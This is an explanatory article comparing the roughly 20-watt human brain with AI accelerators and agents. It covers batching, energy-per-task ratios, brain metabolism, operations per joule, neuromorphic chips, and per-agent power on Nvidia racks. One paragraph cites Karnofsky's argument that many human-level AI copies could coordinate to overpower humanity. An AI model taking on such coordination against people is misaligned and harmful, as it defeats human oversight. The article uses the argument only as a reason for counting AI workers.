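# Energy per human-equivalent worker: the 20-watt brain and AI accelerators

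## What does it mean to compare a brain and an AI worker in watts?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022 used to run AI systems, draws hundreds of watts, and the company's Rubin chip, which customers began testing in February 2026, draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, according to S&P Global. People compare brains and chips because AI systems now do work that companies used to pay people for. Anyone who plans power stations, or worries about how many such systems could exist, needs to know how much electricity AI uses to do one worker's job. Some writers conclude that the brain is more efficient by orders of magnitude, others that the two are about equal, and a few that AI is more efficient. Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer counts.

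The most familiar comparison is between one brain and a whole machine. Aysha Asif Riaz (2026) writes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?* that a reader's brain makes sense of her article on about 20 watts, while today's AI can need "vast computing infrastructure and energy" to reproduce a small fraction of what a brain does. The gap is much larger when the machine is an entire data center. In November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which serves Anthropic and Amazon, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. At 20 watts each, about 52 million brains could run on the site's 1,037 megawatts.

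A gigawatt data center serves many users at once, so its power draw can't be compared directly with one person's. In *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) argues that comparing the H100's hundreds of watts with the brain's 20 leaves out throughput, the amount of work each does in a given time. He calculated that language models on Nvidia chips used less energy per word than a person talking. But word count is a weak measure of work, since a model can produce thousands of words that help nobody. A better comparison needs a better unit of work and a way to divide a machine's power among the jobs it is doing.

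### Power, energy and shared hardware

Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy. Watt-hours measure the energy it uses over time, as the US Energy Information Administration's guide *Measuring electricity* explains. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a million a megawatt and a billion a gigawatt. A brain running at 20 watts uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day. A 2,000-watt kettle, which has a hundred times the power, uses the same amount of energy in just under five minutes.

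An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Developers first use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, in the model. They then run the finished model to produce output, which is called inference. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average somewhat less than a word.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs, checking the results and trying again. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes the system that he and other AI executives are aiming for as one that can complete jobs lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. Many agents usually run on the same hardware at once, and each of these sessions is a concurrent agent.

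They share hardware because of how inference uses memory. To produce a token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights out of memory, and that reading costs about as much energy for one session as for fifty. Operators therefore process many sessions together, which is batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) / b = m + k / b

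Here b is the number of sessions in the batch, k is the energy used to move the weights, which all the sessions share, and m is the extra energy each session adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that k is 100 joules and m is 1 joule (a joule is one watt for one second). A session running alone uses 101 joules per token, while a session in a batch of 100 uses 2. Batches larger than that save little more energy, because m already accounts for most of what remains, and they make each user wait longer for the next token.

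So an accelerator's wattage doesn't correspond to a fixed number of workers. An agent can appear to use fifty times as much power on a nearly idle accelerator as on a busy one. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that many benchmarks have this problem because they leave out batching and steady traffic, so they tend to overstate energy use relative to the large deployments that handle most inference.

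*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) assigns energy to each request by dividing the batch's total power at each moment by the number of requests then running, and adding up those shares over the life of the request. If a server draws 8,000 watts while running 100 agents, each accounts for 80 watts. If 80 of them finish and the draw stays the same, the remaining 20 account for 400 watts each.

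### Two forms of the energy ratio

Assigning each agent a share of power allows a fair comparison with the brain. The energy ratio used for this comparison can take two forms, the power form and the work form.

The power form is the power one running agent draws divided by the 20 watts a brain draws. It compares the two while both are working and doesn't measure how much work each does.

The work form compares the energy an AI and a brain use to do the same work. Its unit is the workday-equivalent, the AI output that matches what a person does in eight hours at a stated kind of work. The result is the energy the AI uses for one workday-equivalent divided by the 160 watt-hours the brain uses over those eight hours. A result below 1 means the AI used less energy than the brain.

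Speed connects the two. If an agent gets through the work s times as fast as the person, then

work form = power form / s

and a high enough s can reverse the verdict. The figures for both agents in this table are invented.

| | Power while working | Time for one day's work | Energy for one day's work | Power form | Work form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 8 hours | 160 Wh | 1 | 1 |
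| Fast agent | 200 W | 15 minutes | 50 Wh | 10 | 0.31 |
| Slow agent | 10 W | 40 hours | 400 Wh | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The fast agent draws ten times the brain's power but finishes the day's work in a quarter of an hour, so it uses less than a third of the energy. The slow agent draws little power at any moment but uses two and a half times as much energy by the time it finishes.

A rough estimate in Anand's blog post *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains* shows the same pattern with figures meant to be realistic. For a typical task from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, Anand assumes that a person needs about 6.7 hours and 135 watt-hours of brain energy, and that an AI agent needs 4.5 minutes and 50 to 500 watt-hours. In the work form of the comparison, the agent uses 0.4 to 3.7 times as much energy as the brain, which is close to parity. In the power form, the same figures imply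 that it draws 33 to 333 times as much power. The upper end means 6.7 kilowatts for a single agent, nearly the draw of three Rubin chips, which is hard to reconcile with batching. Either his upper energy figure is too high or his running time is too short.

### From watts to a head count

The number of AI workers that a power supply can run follows by division:

number of workers = usable power / facility power per worker, or N = P / w

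Usable power, P, is the electricity left for agents after training and other uses. Facility power is everything a data center draws, including servers, networking, cooling and conversion losses. The worker in the formula is a human-equivalent worker, meaning the amount of running AI that yields one person's output at a stated kind of work, which is seldom the same as one agent. The fast agent in the table does 32 people's work while it runs, so if its 200 watts are facility power, w is 200 / 32, or 6.25 watts. One megawatt runs 5,000 such agents at a time, equal to 160,000 human-equivalent workers. Because the agents can run around the clock, the same megawatt yields 480,000 workday-equivalents over 24 hours. A headline could use any of these three figures to describe the same hardware.

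Writers more often do this calculation in computing power than in electricity. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the available computing power by the amount needed to run one AGI, an artificial general intelligence that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Both methods give the same answer if the writer knows how many watts the computing takes.

One reason to estimate the number of AI workers is safety. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated against it. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. On those assumptions, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a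 year each. The number also matters to economists and energy planners. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) starts from the idea that a shortage of labor limits growth, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* warns that forecasts could fall short if AI takes over large amounts of human work.

### Speed, quality and the boundary

Every value of w depends on three choices: how fast the AI works compared with a person, how good the work has to be, and which energy use to count. The effects multiply, so two careful people whose choices differ by a factor of 10 on speed, 4 on quality and 2.5 on energy use can get values 100 times apart even if they agree on every measurement.

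Some of the widest differences between estimates come from the speed assumed for one worker. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose calculation *Counting AGIs* retraces, took 10 tokens a second as one human's pace and estimated that the hardware that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week and estimates that the whole world could support 6.8 million. At Davidson's pace, the same supply of tokens would support 68 million. Neither definition establishes how much work a token represents.

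In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's output was equivalent to, and its methods gave widely different answers. One method used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, to equate a working day with 240,000 tokens. Another used the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed for software tasks that take humans a known amount of time, which gave 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was producing 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 80 million workers by the first method and 2.4 to 24 million by the second. A third method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's, gave only 100,000 workers. The estimate based on software tasks deserves the most trust of the three, since it at least starts from finished work.

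Timing agents and people on the same job avoids the token problem. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) did this across several occupations and found that agents took 88.6% less time, which makes them nearly nine times as fast. Amodei expects the systems he describes to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. However, faster responses call for smaller batches, which raise each agent's share of the power, so a comparison must take s and the wattage from the same deployment.

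Fast work is of little use if it is bad. Zeinali and colleagues had an AI judge compare each output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and gave credit only for a win or a tie. They still counted the energy used by failed attempts, so if half of all attempts succeed, each success takes twice the energy of an attempt. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 24B finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so counting finished tasks instead of correct ones made its energy use per task look about a quarter lower. If a model never succeeds, its energy per success is undefined, and no amount of electricity would make it equivalent to a human worker at that job.

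The human standard can also change. When Zeinali and colleagues replaced their unaided experts with experts who had used AI themselves, the model they tested, GLM 5.2, matched the human work about half as often, and the expert time it saved per joule fell by 65%, although the model and its energy use had not changed. Even with a fixed standard, energy use varies widely between models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that among models scoring above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, a correct answer used from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours of accelerator energy, depending on the model and the hardware.

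The accelerator is the easiest part to meter, but counting only its energy leaves out much of the total. In the agent systems that *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) profiled, the accelerator used 58.8% of the system's energy on mathematics problems, and most of the rest went to the ordinary processor and other components in the same machine. The building uses additional power. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get the facility's power, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise puts the chips' share at less than half. Chips usually run below their rated power, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives what a site must be able to supply, which is more than it typically uses.

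The human figure also depends on what is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's full 20 watts toward the task in hand, reasoning that a person cannot switch off sight, hearing or the regulation of the body while working. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports the OpenAI head's complaint that critics forget the "20 years of life" and the food it takes to train a human. Altman prefers to compare a trained model answering a question with a person answering it, which leaves out training for both, and he thinks AI has "probably" caught up on that measure. Comparing a data center's facility power with the brain's 20 watts is less even-handed, because it includes the AI's cooling but none of the body that keeps the brain alive.

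## Why does a brain need only 20 watts, and does it do more per joule than a chip?

The brain gets nearly all its energy from glucose, the sugar in blood, and burns most of it with oxygen. Physiologists compare the blood entering the brain with the blood leaving it to work out how much oxygen and glucose it has removed. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives the neuroscientist Louis Sokoloff's average of 3.5 milliliters of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of brain. An average brain weighs about 1,400 grams, so it uses 49 milliliters a minute, almost a fifth of what a young adult's whole body uses at rest. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per milliliter of oxygen, so the brain uses roughly 1,030 joules a minute, or 17 watts.

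Starting from glucose gives a slightly higher figure. According to BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, Sokoloff put glucose use at 31 micromoles a minute per 100 grams (a micromole is a fixed number of molecules). A micromole of glucose holds about 2.8 joules, so a whole brain takes in about 1,215 joules a minute, or 20 watts. But each glucose molecule needs six oxygen molecules to burn completely, and the brain uses only enough oxygen to burn 26 of the 31 micromoles, leaving 16% unburned. So the brain burns 17 of the 20 watts it takes in as glucose.

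Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* gets the 12-watt figure by taking the body's resting metabolic rate as 1,300 kilocalories a day, or 63 watts, and assigning a fifth of it to the brain, which gives 12.6 watts. The fifth is about right, but 1,300 kilocalories is low for many adults. If the body uses 100 watts, as Olin-Ammentorp assumes, the brain's fifth is 20 watts. Sokoloff's figures are more trustworthy because they come from the brain's own blood supply. Using 12 watts instead of 20 would raise every energy ratio by only two-thirds, which is small compared with the disagreements over speed and quality.

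### What hard thinking adds

A brain uses almost as much energy at rest as it does at work. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed brain-imaging research and put the extra glucose used in goal-directed thinking at about 5%. Much of the evidence comes from positron-emission tomography (PET), in which volunteers receive radioactive glucose and a scanner shows where it collects in the brain. During a task, the regions that handle it use more glucose, but activity falls in a network that is busiest at rest, which offsets some of the increase.

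Five percent of 20 watts is 1 watt, or 8 watt-hours over a working day in which the brain uses about 160. That may be an underestimate for demanding jobs. According to Scientific American, most experiments use one moderately difficult task and rarely last more than an hour or two. Claude Messier, a psychologist who has reviewed many of these studies, suspects that researchers would see clearer effects if they pushed volunteers harder. Still, he emphasizes that the brain's baseline energy use is high, even in deep sleep.

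The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) that people tire from mental effort because their ancestors evolved where food was scarce, not because they have run out of fuel. If the brain uses 5% more energy for 20 days, the extra equals its usual supply for one day.

The comparisons in the rest of this section use the brain's full 20 watts, because a brain can't do a job on only the 1 watt that the job adds. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the background activity also keeps the brain ready to respond, and that a much quieter brain would be sluggish when a task began. Counting only the added watt is reasonable for estimating how much energy society saves if a person stops doing a job, since that person would be alive and awake anyway. On that basis, a day's work takes 8 watt-hours of brain energy,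 and the AI's energy ratio becomes 20 times higher.

### Where the energy goes

Neurons, the brain's signaling cells, keep a voltage across their outer membranes by pumping sodium out. When a neuron fires, sodium rushes back in and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels along the cell. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter lets sodium into the receiving neuron, which then pumps it out again. The pumps run on ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose, and account for most of the energy the brain uses for signaling.

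Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used by each step of signaling in rodents. Gray matter is the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They calculated how much sodium enters during each step and how much ATP the cell needs to pump that sodium back out. For spikes, they relied on measurements from the giant nerve fiber of a squid, which lets in four times as much sodium as the voltage change requires.

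Mammalian neurons turned out to waste far less, letting in only about 24% more sodium than the minimum needed for a spike. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) redid the calculation with that figure, and the largest energy use shifted from sending spikes to receiving signals.

| Share of signaling energy in the cerebral cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
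|---|---|---|
| Sending spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing transmitter | about 3% | 5% |
| Recycling transmitter | 3% | 4% |

These shares leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and moving materials around the cell. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates that housekeeping takes from 25% of total energy in rodent gray matter to 50% in the whole brain. The balance also varies by tissue. In the cerebellum, which helps control movement, maintaining the resting voltage takes 54% of signaling energy because the region has so many tiny cells with long fibers. In white matter, which is mostly long-distance fibers, Jamadar and colleagues estimate that all signaling uses just 18% of the energy.

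A brain can run on 20 watts largely because its neurons fire infrequently. They average 4 spikes a second, according to Quanta Magazine, although a neuron could carry the most information at about 250. A spike that reaches a synapse releases transmitter only about 20% of the time. Padamsey attributes the low firing rate to evolution favoring the most information per unit of energy, which requires fewer than 10 spikes a second. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that one more spike per second from every neuron would raise oxygen use in rodent gray matter by 145 milliliters per 100 grams an hour, roughly two-thirds of the human brain's average consumption per 100 grams. They concluded that an energy-efficient brain would keep no more than about 15% of its neurons active at once.

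Long-range communication also uses energy, and Jamadar and colleagues report that it can take up to 35 times as much as computation in local circuits. The ratio comes from an energy audit of the human cortex by William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021), who assigned about 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to communication. They counted the integration of signals inside a neuron as computation, and the spikes and transmitter release that carry its output as communication. Using the 0.1 watts as the brain's power in a comparison with a chip would be misleading, because the cortex can't compute anything useful without passing signals between neurons.

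Chips have a similar problem with moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on making artificial networks more like biological ones, cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Fetching the same numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A chip can use each number many times after fetching it, so the ratio for a whole program is much lower.

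### Counting operations per joule

One operation per second per watt is the same as one operation per joule, so a single figure should show whether a brain or a chip computes more with the same energy. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an operation in a brain. Olin-Ammentorp counts one each time a spike reaches a synapse, because an artificial neural network does a multiplication at the equivalent point. He takes the number of synapses as 10^14 to 10^15, the average firing rate as 0.7 spikes a second and the brain's power as 20 watts:

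10^14 × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule

10^15 × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule

The brain therefore performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. He compared this range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators and found that most fell below even the lower figure, though some chips that calculate with low-precision 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. He extrapolated that chips could close the gap over the next decade.

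By this measure, Nvidia's Rubin chip is already within the brain's range. At its launch in January 2026, Nvidia advertised 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for inference, or about 22 trillion per joule at the full 2.3 kilowatts. Chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so about 11 trillion is the fairer number to compare with synaptic events. Both figures assume peak speed, which is rare in practice because the arithmetic units often have to wait for data from memory when running language models.

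The brain's figure is much less certain than the chip's. Olin-Ammentorp's firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second is well below the 4 that Howarth and colleagues assumed for the cortex. At 4 spikes a second, his formula gives 20 to 200 trillion operations per joule. If an operation counts only when the synapse releases transmitter, which happens about 20% of the time, the result falls to 4 to 40 trillion, very close to his original estimate. If we keep his lower firing rate and also exclude failed releases, the result is 0.7 to 7 trillion, and Rubin at peak would then do more operations per joule than the brain.

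### What is a synaptic event worth?

An even larger uncertainty is how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce what a synapse does. A single multiplication is a crude substitute for a synaptic event, which depends on timing, chemistry and the recent history of both cells. If each event took 10 operations to reproduce instead of one, Olin-Ammentorp's range would become 35 to 350 trillion operations per joule. At 100 operations per event, it would be 350 to 3,500 trillion, far beyond any chip in his survey.

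Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined this question at length for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, meaning additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers that can range from very small to very large. He considered four ways to estimate how much would be enough to match the brain:

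- model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- take a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scale up
- use the brain's energy budget and the thermodynamic limits on computing to set a ceiling
- use the amount of communication in the brain as a guide to its computing capacity

He gave the most weight to modeling the mechanisms, which gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the task would require more than 10^21. The retina and visual cortex provided weaker evidence, partly because neuroscientists don't know everything those regions do or how typical they are of the rest of the brain.

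Dividing Carlsmith's range by 20 watts gives 0.5 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule, with 50 trillion at his 10^15 figure. A Rubin chip at its advertised peak would do about 43 times as many operations per joule as the brain if the brain does 10^13 operations per second, and about 1/230 as many if it does 10^17. Neither figure contradicts the neuroscience, so operation counts can't settle which is more efficient.

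Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough with the right software. He didn't measure what the brain does, and his estimates don't depend on it performing anything like floating-point operations. A computer with enough FLOP/s might still run software that wastes them. A chip that does more operations per joule than the brain can still use more energy on a job if its model needs many more operations to finish. For long division, which brains do in a roundabout way, a chip could use less energy than the brain even if it did fewer operations per joule.

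### Does the brain run an exaflop on 20 watts?

Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, makes the most extreme version of the comparison in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. He credits the brain with 10^18 operations a second, or an exaflop, on 20 watts, and contrasts it with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that uses 20 megawatts, a million times the power, to reach an exaflop.

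An exaflop on 20 watts would be 50,000 trillion operations per joule, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range and a thousand times the figure he thought was probably enough. On Olin-Ammentorp's numbers, a brain has between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, so each event would have to count as roughly 1,400 to 14,000 operations to reach an exaflop. A detailed simulation of a synapse's chemistry could use that many, but there is little reason to think that a computer would need to simulate all that chemistry to do a person's work.

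Madhavan told a reader who asked how the brain's exaflop had been measured that it was a back-of-the-envelope estimate. He pointed to published estimates that he placed between 10^15 and 10^18, and said that the assumptions about connections, firing frequencies and bytes per spike could each change by a factor of about ten. His article uses 10^18, and using 10^15 instead would reduce the brain's advantage over Frontier from millionfold to thousandfold.

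Frontier also represents AI hardware poorly, because it was designed for scientific calculations in which small errors matter, while AI models work well with short, imprecise numbers. NIST's article itself calls running low-precision networks on high-precision hardware tremendously inefficient. Rubin's advertised rate per joule is more than 400 times Frontier's, although Rubin's operations are simpler and its figure covers only the chip.

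| Estimate | Operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 0.5 |
| Brain, Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 to 35 |
| Brain, same method at 4 spikes a second | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 | 20 to 200 |
| Brain, probably enough according to Carlsmith | 10^15 | 50 |
| Brain, high end of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 5,000 |
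| Brain, exaflop claim from NIST | 10^18 | 50,000 |
| Frontier supercomputer | 10^18 | 0.05 |
| Nvidia Rubin, advertised 4-bit peak | 5 × 10^16 | 22 |

### Memory where the computing happens

The brain has a firmer advantage in how it uses memory. A synapse stores information in the strength of its connection and applies that strength when a signal arrives, so the brain doesn't have to fetch the information from a separate memory. Most chips store a model's weights in one place and do arithmetic in another. Riaz calls the inefficiency of moving data between the two the Von Neumann bottleneck, a term the computer scientist John Backus introduced in 1978.

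The brain also seems to store much more than any one chip. Olin-Ammentorp estimates its capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, an estimate of how much information the strength of one synapse can hold (enough to distinguish about 26 levels). The largest of the 170 accelerators in his survey held 288 gigabytes, which is also the amount Nvidia lists for Rubin. Matching the brain's capacity would take about 200 to 2,000 Rubin chips, which would draw 470 kilowatts to 4.7 megawatts at full power.

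Simulating a brain in detail can need even more memory. Carlsmith describes a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This illustrates why matching the brain's FLOP/s wouldn't be enough to match the brain.

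An AI worker doesn't need to store everything a brain does. Much of what a person remembers has no bearing on their job, and a language model can do useful work with far less memory. It's easier to see how separating memory from arithmetic affects a chip when the model is small. Olin-Ammentorp's example has 10 billion weights of 8 bits each, which fill 10 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 84 megabytes of fast memory close to its arithmetic units, so it has to stream nearly all the weights from main memory for every token.

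Suppose the chip draws 500 watts and serves a single user. Its main memory can deliver about 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 330 times a second and produce at most 330 tokens in that time. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication per read, which makes 3.3 trillion multiplications a second and leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. That is 0.0066 trillion multiplications per joule, less than 1/500 of the bottom of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain.

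Batching removes most of this inefficiency. With 100 users, the multiplications per joule rise almost a hundredfold, though any extra power the busier chip draws reduces the gain. A brain has no equivalent but doesn't need one, because it is already efficient with a single stream of thought. It also responds without the delays of a large batch.

How much this advantage matters depends on where the AI runs. A data center with thousands of agents can nearly always fill its batches, so the brain's efficiency with a single stream gives human work little energy advantage there. A household robot or a drone that can't send its requests to a data center has to spend the full energy of reading its model on its own single stream of work.

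Chip designers can reduce the energy used to move data by putting more memory next to the arithmetic circuits. The fast memory used there, SRAM, needs six transistors for each bit and takes up a lot of space, and recent manufacturing advances have hardly shrunk it. Even chips the size of a silicon wafer may need external memory for large models. The alternative is to link many chips so that each holds a small part of the model.

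### What brain-inspired chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips borrow more directly from the brain. They combine memory and processing, use networks in which most values are zero, and calculate only when something changes. Riaz gives the example of event cameras, whose pixels respond individually to changes in a scene. An ordinary video camera captures every pixel dozens of times a second, even if nothing has moved. Event cameras use a fraction of the power and have tracked objects and debris in space. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that have to run on very little power.

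Some experimental systems are much larger. Sandia, a US national laboratory, hosts Intel's Hala Point and a SpiNNaker 2 machine, which uses a large mesh of the low-power processor cores common in phones. Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. A human brain has about 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses. Intel reported in 2024 that Hala Point exceeded 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, but so is Rubin's figure.

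A 2024 result from IBM comes closer to the work that AI agents do. IBM researchers ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole chips, which keep all the weights in memory beside the arithmetic units. The system took less than a millisecond per token and was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding GPU in the comparison. This is good evidence for putting memory next to the arithmetic units. It doesn't imply a 73-fold saving in a data center that batches its requests, because GPUs are least efficient when they have to respond too quickly to use large batches.

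The model IBM ran is also much smaller than a frontier model. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights or more, over 300 times as many. At the same density, a trillion weights would fill more than 5,000 NorthPole chips, and the energy needed to pass data between them could offset some of the saving. Until someone runs a model of that size on neuromorphic hardware and measures the energy per task, there is no good reason to assume the advantage would hold at that scale. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs and take over the jobs where their efficiency is decisive, which for now are mostly in sensors and small devices.

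## How much power does one running AI agent draw?

On Nvidia's GB300, a coding agent running a large open-weight model draws about 16 watts of accelerator power, slightly less than the brain's 20 watts. Including its share of the data center's other power use, the agent draws roughly 40 to 60 watts. On chips one generation older, the same agent draws about 385 watts of accelerator power alone. An agent running a larger model at a higher speed has drawn more than a kilowatt on the GB300. Most of this variation comes from differences in how many agents can share a chip.

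### What the agents share

Sessions in a batch share each reading of the model's weights, but each session has its own context, which is everything the model has read and written so far. The chip stores this context in a processed form called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. It still has to read the cache from memory each time.

Olin-Ammentorp's formula for energy per token can also be written as

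E(b) = (mb + k) / b

Reading the weights accounts for most of k, and reading a session's own context is part of m.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, provide measurements that can replace the invented figures used earlier. They ran 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, and metered the chips. With 128 chat sessions on one B200, a model called Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token. With 512 sessions it used 0.151. Two measurements are enough to solve for both constants:

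m + k/128 = 0.209

m + k/512 = 0.151

This gives k ≈ 9.9 joules and m ≈ 0.13 joules. The value of k is physically reasonable. The model's 32 billion weights fill 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the chip can read 8 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 8 milliseconds. The chip is rated at 1,200 watts, so it uses at most about 10 joules in that time.

By this formula, a session alone on the chip would use about 10 joules per token, 66 times as much as one of 512 sessions sharing it. This extrapolates well beyond the measurements, and few operators would dedicate a B200 to a single user. Across the batch sizes Chung and colleagues tested, larger batches typically cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

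The same model used much more energy when it had to reason through hard problems. Its answers averaged 7,035 tokens instead of 627, and the longer sessions took up so much memory that the chip could hold only 128 at once. Energy per token doubled to 0.312 joules. Part of the increase came from reading longer contexts, since the reasoning sessions used 1.5 times as much energy per token as the chats even at the same batch size. The rest came from spreading the energy of reading the model's weights over fewer sessions.

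Energy per token can also fall while a request's total energy use rises. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the fixed energy of a request from the part that grows with its length. A longer answer uses more energy in total but spreads the fixed part over more tokens.

### A trillion weights on one rack

Agents usually run on models much larger than Qwen 3 32B. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. When the rack serves hundreds of sessions, their tokens use different experts, so the rack still has to read all the weights.

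At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them takes 0.87 milliseconds. Epoch AI's basic request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The rack has to read the weights 1,000 times to write the output, which takes 868 milliseconds however many sessions there are. Each session adds about 265 megabytes of context to every reading, or half a millisecond over the whole answer:

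reading time ≈ 868 + 0.5b milliseconds

This has the same shape as mb + k, with time in place of energy. Each session also needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, most of it to process the 8,000 tokens of input. The rack can do arithmetic for some sessions while it reads memory for others, so the batch takes as long as the total reading time or the total arithmetic time, whichever is longer. The two are equal at 869 sessions. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy and larger batches no longer reduce the time per session. If reading were the only limit, larger batches would keep helping until b was well over a thousand.

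We can estimate energy use by assuming the chips draw their full rated power throughout. Nvidia lists 1,200 watts for each chip of this generation, so all 72 would draw 86.4 kilowatts.

| Sessions on the rack | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Chip energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 0.79 J |
| 300 | 1.02 s | 294,000 | 0.29 J |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 0.13 J |
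| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 0.13 J |

The table starts at 100 because the formula fails for small batches, where the rack can skip experts that no request uses. The table's speeds are also theoretical. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with an extra 5 milliseconds of delay per token. Correcting for these differences lowered its estimate for the rack to 400,000 tokens a second, or 0.22 joules per token.

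That estimate includes speculative decoding, another way to produce more tokens each time the weights are read. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It also lowers the batch size needed to keep the arithmetic units fully used, because each session requires more computation per pass.

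### How context uses up the saving

An agent's context grows as it opens files and runs commands. Epoch AI calculates that lengthening the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens shrinks the useful batch from 869 sessions to 130. This is because attention, the step in which a model relates each token to all the earlier ones, requires arithmetic that grows with the square of the input's length.

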